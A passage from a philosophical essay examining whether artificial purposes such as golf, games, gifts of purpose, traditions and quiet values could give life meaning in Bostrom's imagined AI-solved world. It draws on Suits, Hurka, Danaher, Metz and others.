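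All these players still live in a world where human effort is needed. The winner of the LG Cup, a major Go tournament, received 300 million won in June 2026 (Star News Korea, 2026). An amateur who plays chess online in the evening may enjoy it partly as a rest from work. Their persistence is good evidence that people can go on caring about a game at which machines are far better, but much weaker evidence that games could fill a life in which nothing else required effort.

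Lee's case is hard to interpret for a related reason, because Go was also his living. *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (연 [Yeon], 2026) reports that in August 2026 he described himself as another person who had lost his job to AI and said there was no need to panic.

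## Whether a made-up purpose is worth having

Bostrom himself raises the objection that people can care a great deal about an artificial purpose that does not deserve it. He told Greenberg that nobody really needs to get a ball into a hole or defeat the boss monsters in a computer game, so these are "fake purposes in some sense". At present, though, a great deal in the world does need doing.

The golfer's purpose is real in that she has it, acts on it and may fail. But she has no reason to break 90 except that she chose that goal. If she had picked 95, or tennis, nothing would have been worse. A doctor treating pneumonia has a further reason, because the patient would be ill whatever the doctor had decided to care about.

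### The end of *The Grasshopper*

Suits, who thought games the supreme good, ends *The Grasshopper* with this worry. Early in the book, the hero describes a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing games without knowing it, and anyone he convinces of this vanishes. At the end he has a vision that explains the dream. In it, the people in utopia who build houses by hand or redo old science for sport come to feel that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the machines' houses and that the solved problems of science need solving again. They win others over, denounce the computers as enemies of humanity, and ban them. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science keep humanity alive, and games are again a pastime between serious tasks. If someone convinced these people that they had been playing all along,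 they would feel that their lives had been nothing.

The Grasshopper concludes that most people cannot find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful. He then wonders whether the dream expressed a fear for humanity or a fear that his thesis was wrong. He points out that it cannot have been both, because humanity is in danger only if the thesis is right, but he dies without saying which it was.

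The vision is a prediction that people would be horrified, and their horror might be mistaken. It also depends on a deception, since they wrongly believed they were saving humanity. Weekend golfers already know that golf is a game, so being told this would not upset them. Bostrom should be troubled instead by an earlier moment in the story, when the utopians, who knew their games were games, gave them up because they preferred to be useful.

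Once people ban computers, a family without a carpenter really does have to sleep outdoors, so the carpenter's work is useful again. But it is useful only because of a law that people could quickly repeal.

### What difficulty is worth

In his half of *Games and the Good*, Hurka gives the best-known defence of goals that do not matter in themselves. He argues that a good game is worth playing for two reasons, both of which he finds in Suits's definition of a game.

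The rules of a good game forbid the easy ways to reach the goal, so success is hard, and Hurka holds that achieving something hard is good in itself. He compares achievement, in which a person makes the world match her intention, with knowledge, in which her mind matches the world. Just as a law that explains many facts is more worth knowing than a stray fact, carrying out a plan with many interdependent steps is a greater achievement than a single lucky stroke. A golfer who finishes in 88, for example, has judged the wind, chosen her clubs, and played short of a bunker on one hole so that she could reach the green with her next shot.

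Hurka also finds value in the player's attitude. She accepts the rules because they make the game hard, and that difficulty is what makes playing it good. Hurka counts loving a good activity for what makes it good as a further good. A professional who plays only for the prize money still achieves something difficult, but lacks this further good.

On this account, golf's trivial goal is not a defect. Aristotle thought that a process aimed at an outside result gets its value from that result. Hurka contrasts this with a modern view, which he finds in Marx and Nietzsche, that the process can have value of its own. He considers games the clearest example because, in golf for instance, getting the ball in the hole has no value.

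John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of the paper, thinks the central good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, golf is still worth playing, but Bostrom's fourth defence (artificial purpose) adds less to his third (autotelic activity) than it seemed to, because play is already autotelic.

Another reply questions whether difficulty makes an activity valuable. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Counting every blade in a large park would be very hard, but few people would think the man had achieved anything worth the trouble. Hurka can answer that the task is long but simple, with no real plan to carry out. But if the man counted by an intricate method of forty steps, each depending on the one before, Hurka would have to say that the count had some value. That may seem absurd, although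 the counting is now rather like chess, which most people are willing to call an achievement.

If a surgeon's operation is exactly as difficult as the golfer's round, it has everything Hurka finds valuable in the golf, and it also saves a patient's life. Hurka's argument therefore rebuts the claim that made-up purposes are worthless, but not the claim that they are worth less than the purposes they would replace.

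The philosopher John Danaher is willing to make that exchange. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that people should welcome the end of work, but he worries that machines will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He compares two responses. In a "cyborg utopia" people upgrade themselves to keep up with the machines and so keep the link. In a "virtual utopia" they leave the serious outcomes to machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits in which little is at stake. These can be ordinary games, such as chess in a park, and don't require a headset. He prefers the virtual utopia, where players can still develop skill and craftsmanship, make friends, behave well or badly, and achieve difficult things. Since people's tastes differ, they can choose among many worlds of play.

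Danaher's players really act, unlike the users of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Nozick expected people to refuse the machine, partly because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. Danaher's players also know that they are playing, and they can have real opponents and real friends. The objection that they live in an illusion therefore fails, but playing games still doesn't give a woman who wanted to cure a disease what she wanted.

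Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that most people aren't revolutionising society now either, and are "just sort of getting by", which would help Danaher's case. That is true, but getting by includes cooking dinner for the children and sitting up with a sick parent, and in a post-instrumental world nobody would depend on a person for those things either.

### A wish that only one person can grant

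Bostrom does not leave the fakeness charge at golf. He thinks that utopians could also have some natural purposes, which exist without anyone's having simply made up a goal for herself, and he explains the idea with two people, A and B:

1. A wants B's preferences to be satisfied.
2. B would prefer that A do a certain thing herself.
3. So A can get what she wants only by doing it.

Suppose Ben would like his sister Anna to play the cello at his birthday party. A robot cellist would play better, but it would not give Ben what he wants. A golfer has to add the condition "reached by me" to her own goal, whereas Ben's wish already requires that Anna be the one who plays. Anna also cared about Ben before she heard of his wish. According to Davis in Arena Magazine, the book calls what a friend gives in this way the "gift of purpose".

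Suppose Ben formed the wish only to give Anna something to do. Bostrom would still count her purpose as real, and he is right that a need is generally no less real because of how it arose. A lonely man may buy a dog to have something to look after, but the dog still has to eat. Whether Ben has a need like the dog's depends on what he now wants. If he has come to long for the cello, perhaps by editing his own mind, Anna will disappoint him by refusing. If he merely thinks practising would be good for her, he wants her to have a purpose, and the cello is a means to it. She would then be playing for his sake while he listened for hers, and neither would lose anything if they both admitted they would rather go for a walk.

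Now suppose that Ben really longs for it but could erase the longing with no downside, as he could in a plastic world. Erasing it would be a shortcut for Anna only if all she wants is for Ben to have no unsatisfied preferences. Most affection seems instead to involve wanting the other person to get what they wish for. If a friend dreams of seeing Venice, a pill that makes her forget about Venice does not fulfill her dream. So Anna's purpose can survive even though Ben could erase his wish, but it lasts only as long as he chooses to keep that wish.

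The possibility of erasure is a bigger problem for Alexander's version, in which a man pledges to be sad unless somebody climbs Everest. His sadness is bad for him whatever it is about, and the quickest way to relieve it is to switch it off. A woman who cared about him would surely ask him to do that before she attempted the climb. If he refused, he would be using his unhappiness to pressure her, which is closer to blackmail than to a gift.

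Alexander's complaint that the scheme is gimmicky seems fair for this version. He notes that the person who makes the pledge also benefits, because supplying someone else with a purpose is a way of making a difference. Each has something to do only because the other needed something to do. Alexander adds that someone with stricter standards will want to make a difference that does not depend on anyone choosing to arrange it for her.

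### Traditions, ancestors and quiet values

Traditions are Bostrom's less contrived example. He told Greenberg that if people built robots to perform a community's rituals, the tradition would not count as having continued. Greenberg's example was a wedding speech. A guest who has an AI write it may deliver an excellent speech and still disappoint the couple, who wanted the guest's own thoughts.

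Religious duties fit the pattern well. Alexander remarks that nobody can build a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur, and that an atheist might get a similar effect by honouring a hard-working grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her. The grandmother's wish passes both of the tests that trouble Ben. She did not form it to keep her grandchildren busy, and she cannot erase it because she is dead. It is uncertain whether a dead woman can gain or lose anything. If she cannot, the grandchildren may still owe her something, but no living person is worse off when they forget.

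Alexander doubts that religion would last in its present form. People with vastly enhanced intelligence might work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, the ritual loses its point for believers, and if one is, going to church might come to feel like doing one's taxes. He also asks how people could pray when they had no unmet needs, or atone when they could edit the sinfulness out of themselves. His objection counts against praying for help and atoning more than against giving thanks, and it doesn't apply to the example of the grandmother.

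A natural purpose can still be a poor one to build a life on. Ozy Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, worries about futures that are not horrible but "just kind of blah", and quotes Clara Collier's portrait of the duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV. Saint-Simon lived at the richest and most refined court in Europe, and he spent most of his life in litigation over which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. These goals were not invented for fun but came from the kind of ties to other people and to custom that Bostrom relies on, and Saint-Simon's dignity was always at stake. A game of chess seems a better use of an afternoon, even though its goal is artificial.

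Bostrom would look for the better artificial purposes among what he calls quiet or subtle values, such as honouring ancestors, keeping up traditions, and giving a beautiful shape to one's life and one's dealings with other people. He suggests that urgent needs, such as preventing pain and fighting injustice, now hide these fainter reasons to act, as the sun hides the stars by day. Many of these values are aesthetic, and he says lives in a solved world "might become more like artworks". Such values often require a person's own action, because the significance of a work can depend on who made it, why, and how.

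The economist Tyler Cowen expects something similar in the nearer future. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said that philosophers and musicians would compete with AI by putting as much personal meaning as possible into their work. When Taylor Swift sings about love, listeners care that a woman in love is singing. Cowen also thinks people will be "drenched in meaning" for a long time, because they will have to rebuild every institution around AI. But that rebuilding would take place on the way to a solved world, and he allows that people in the distant future may pick up a flute or pet a sheep.

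Bostrom thinks it would make sense for people to care more about quiet values once they no longer have urgent needs to meet. This is plausible as advice about where to direct attention. A man who neglected his grandmother's grave during a war should visit it when peace comes. But the grave is no more important than it was before, and he may fairly say that nothing he does now matters as much as what he did in the war. Quiet values could likewise fill a person's days and still matter less in total than the needs they replaced.

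### Meaning without being useful

A person can have a purpose and still doubt that her life means anything. A golfer trying to break 90 has a purpose until she succeeds. Bostrom treats it as a separate question whether her life as a whole connects with something that matters.

Bostrom considers Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life. According to Hammerton's review, Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom concedes that utopian lives would lack a crucial ingredient by this standard, because people whose effort is redundant no longer produce value. He replies that they could still be virtuous people who love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has today, and he asks why that should not be enough.

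The reply has some merit. Someone who claims to love justice today but does nothing for it is a hypocrite, because there is so much to do. In a solved world the same inactivity would not be a failing, because nothing would be left to do. But this shows only that the utopian is not to blame. Her life might still lack what a nurse's life has.

Hurka's argument offers another way to answer Metz, one in which artificial purpose plays a part. If difficult achievement is good in itself, a golfer who breaks 90 has produced a little value that a machine could not have produced for her. Metz would probably not be satisfied, because in *Meaning in Life* (2013) he connects meaning with the fundamental conditions of human existence, and golf has little to do with them.

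Bostrom develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". According to Hammerton, a life can be meaningful on this theory through loving and appreciating the good, so despite the name, "purpose" here cannot require productive effort. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals.

Miloš Agatonović (2025) would reject artificial purpose in principle. He objects that Bostrom, in describing a solved world, overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and the meaning and values of human life, since people have traditionally realised themselves through work. The force of this objection depends on what counts as work. Contented pensioners count against it if work means employment. If work means using one's powers to make something, Suits's utopian carpenter works all day, so a solved world can still contain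 work. The objection is strongest if work must also meet somebody's need, and it then comes close to Metz's.

David Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, thinks work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many people enjoy the company at work but not the tasks. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn that averts doom.) He suggests that people could keep the company without the tedium in something like a much improved village. He points out that meanings fade all the time, as with old love affairs and forgotten public rows, and that new ones replace them. He also thinks it is a mistake to look for "real" meaning in the future or in some absolute or cosmic realm, because meaning exists only here and now.

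That would be a good answer to someone who calls golf fake because it has no cosmic significance. But the charge Bostrom considers compares golf with feeding a hungry child, which is entirely a here-and-now concern.

In the Financial Times' *The dystopian fantasy of uselessness*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave rejects the ideas that an activity has meaning only for whoever is best at it, that meaning requires a struggle to survive, and that today's jobs are the measure of worthwhile activity. He has run marathons without ever expecting to win, because he cared about doing his best "in a spirit of community and celebration". He adds that old people in many rich countries rate themselves happier than any younger age group does, although more of them have retired. This is evidence that people can be content without jobs, but Metz could accept it, since his theory is not about contentment.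 Many retired people also look after grandchildren, which is useful. Cave does not think leisure is enough by itself, and he wants governments to support active lives through adult education, access to nature, and a larger say for people in their neighbourhoods. His *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) calls for a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope".

According to Hammerton, Bostrom also thinks that even if utopian lives had less meaning, their pleasure and beauty might make up for it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one source of value against another, so nobody can tell whether pleasure and beauty would be enough.

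Whether more pleasure can compensate for less meaning depends on how the two combine to make a life good. Suppose a present-day life has 10 units of pleasure and 10 of meaning, and a utopian life has 1,000 of pleasure and 1 of meaning. If the value of a life is the sum of its parts, the utopian life is better, by 1,001 to 20. If a life is only as good as its weakest part, the present-day life is better, by 10 to 1, and no further increase in pleasure would change that. Both rules are too crude for anyone to hold, but anyone who thinks pleasure can compensate for lost meaning needs a rule closer to the first than to the second, and has to explain why it is right. Hammerton allows that Bostrom might answer that he did not write the book to settle technical questions in value theory.
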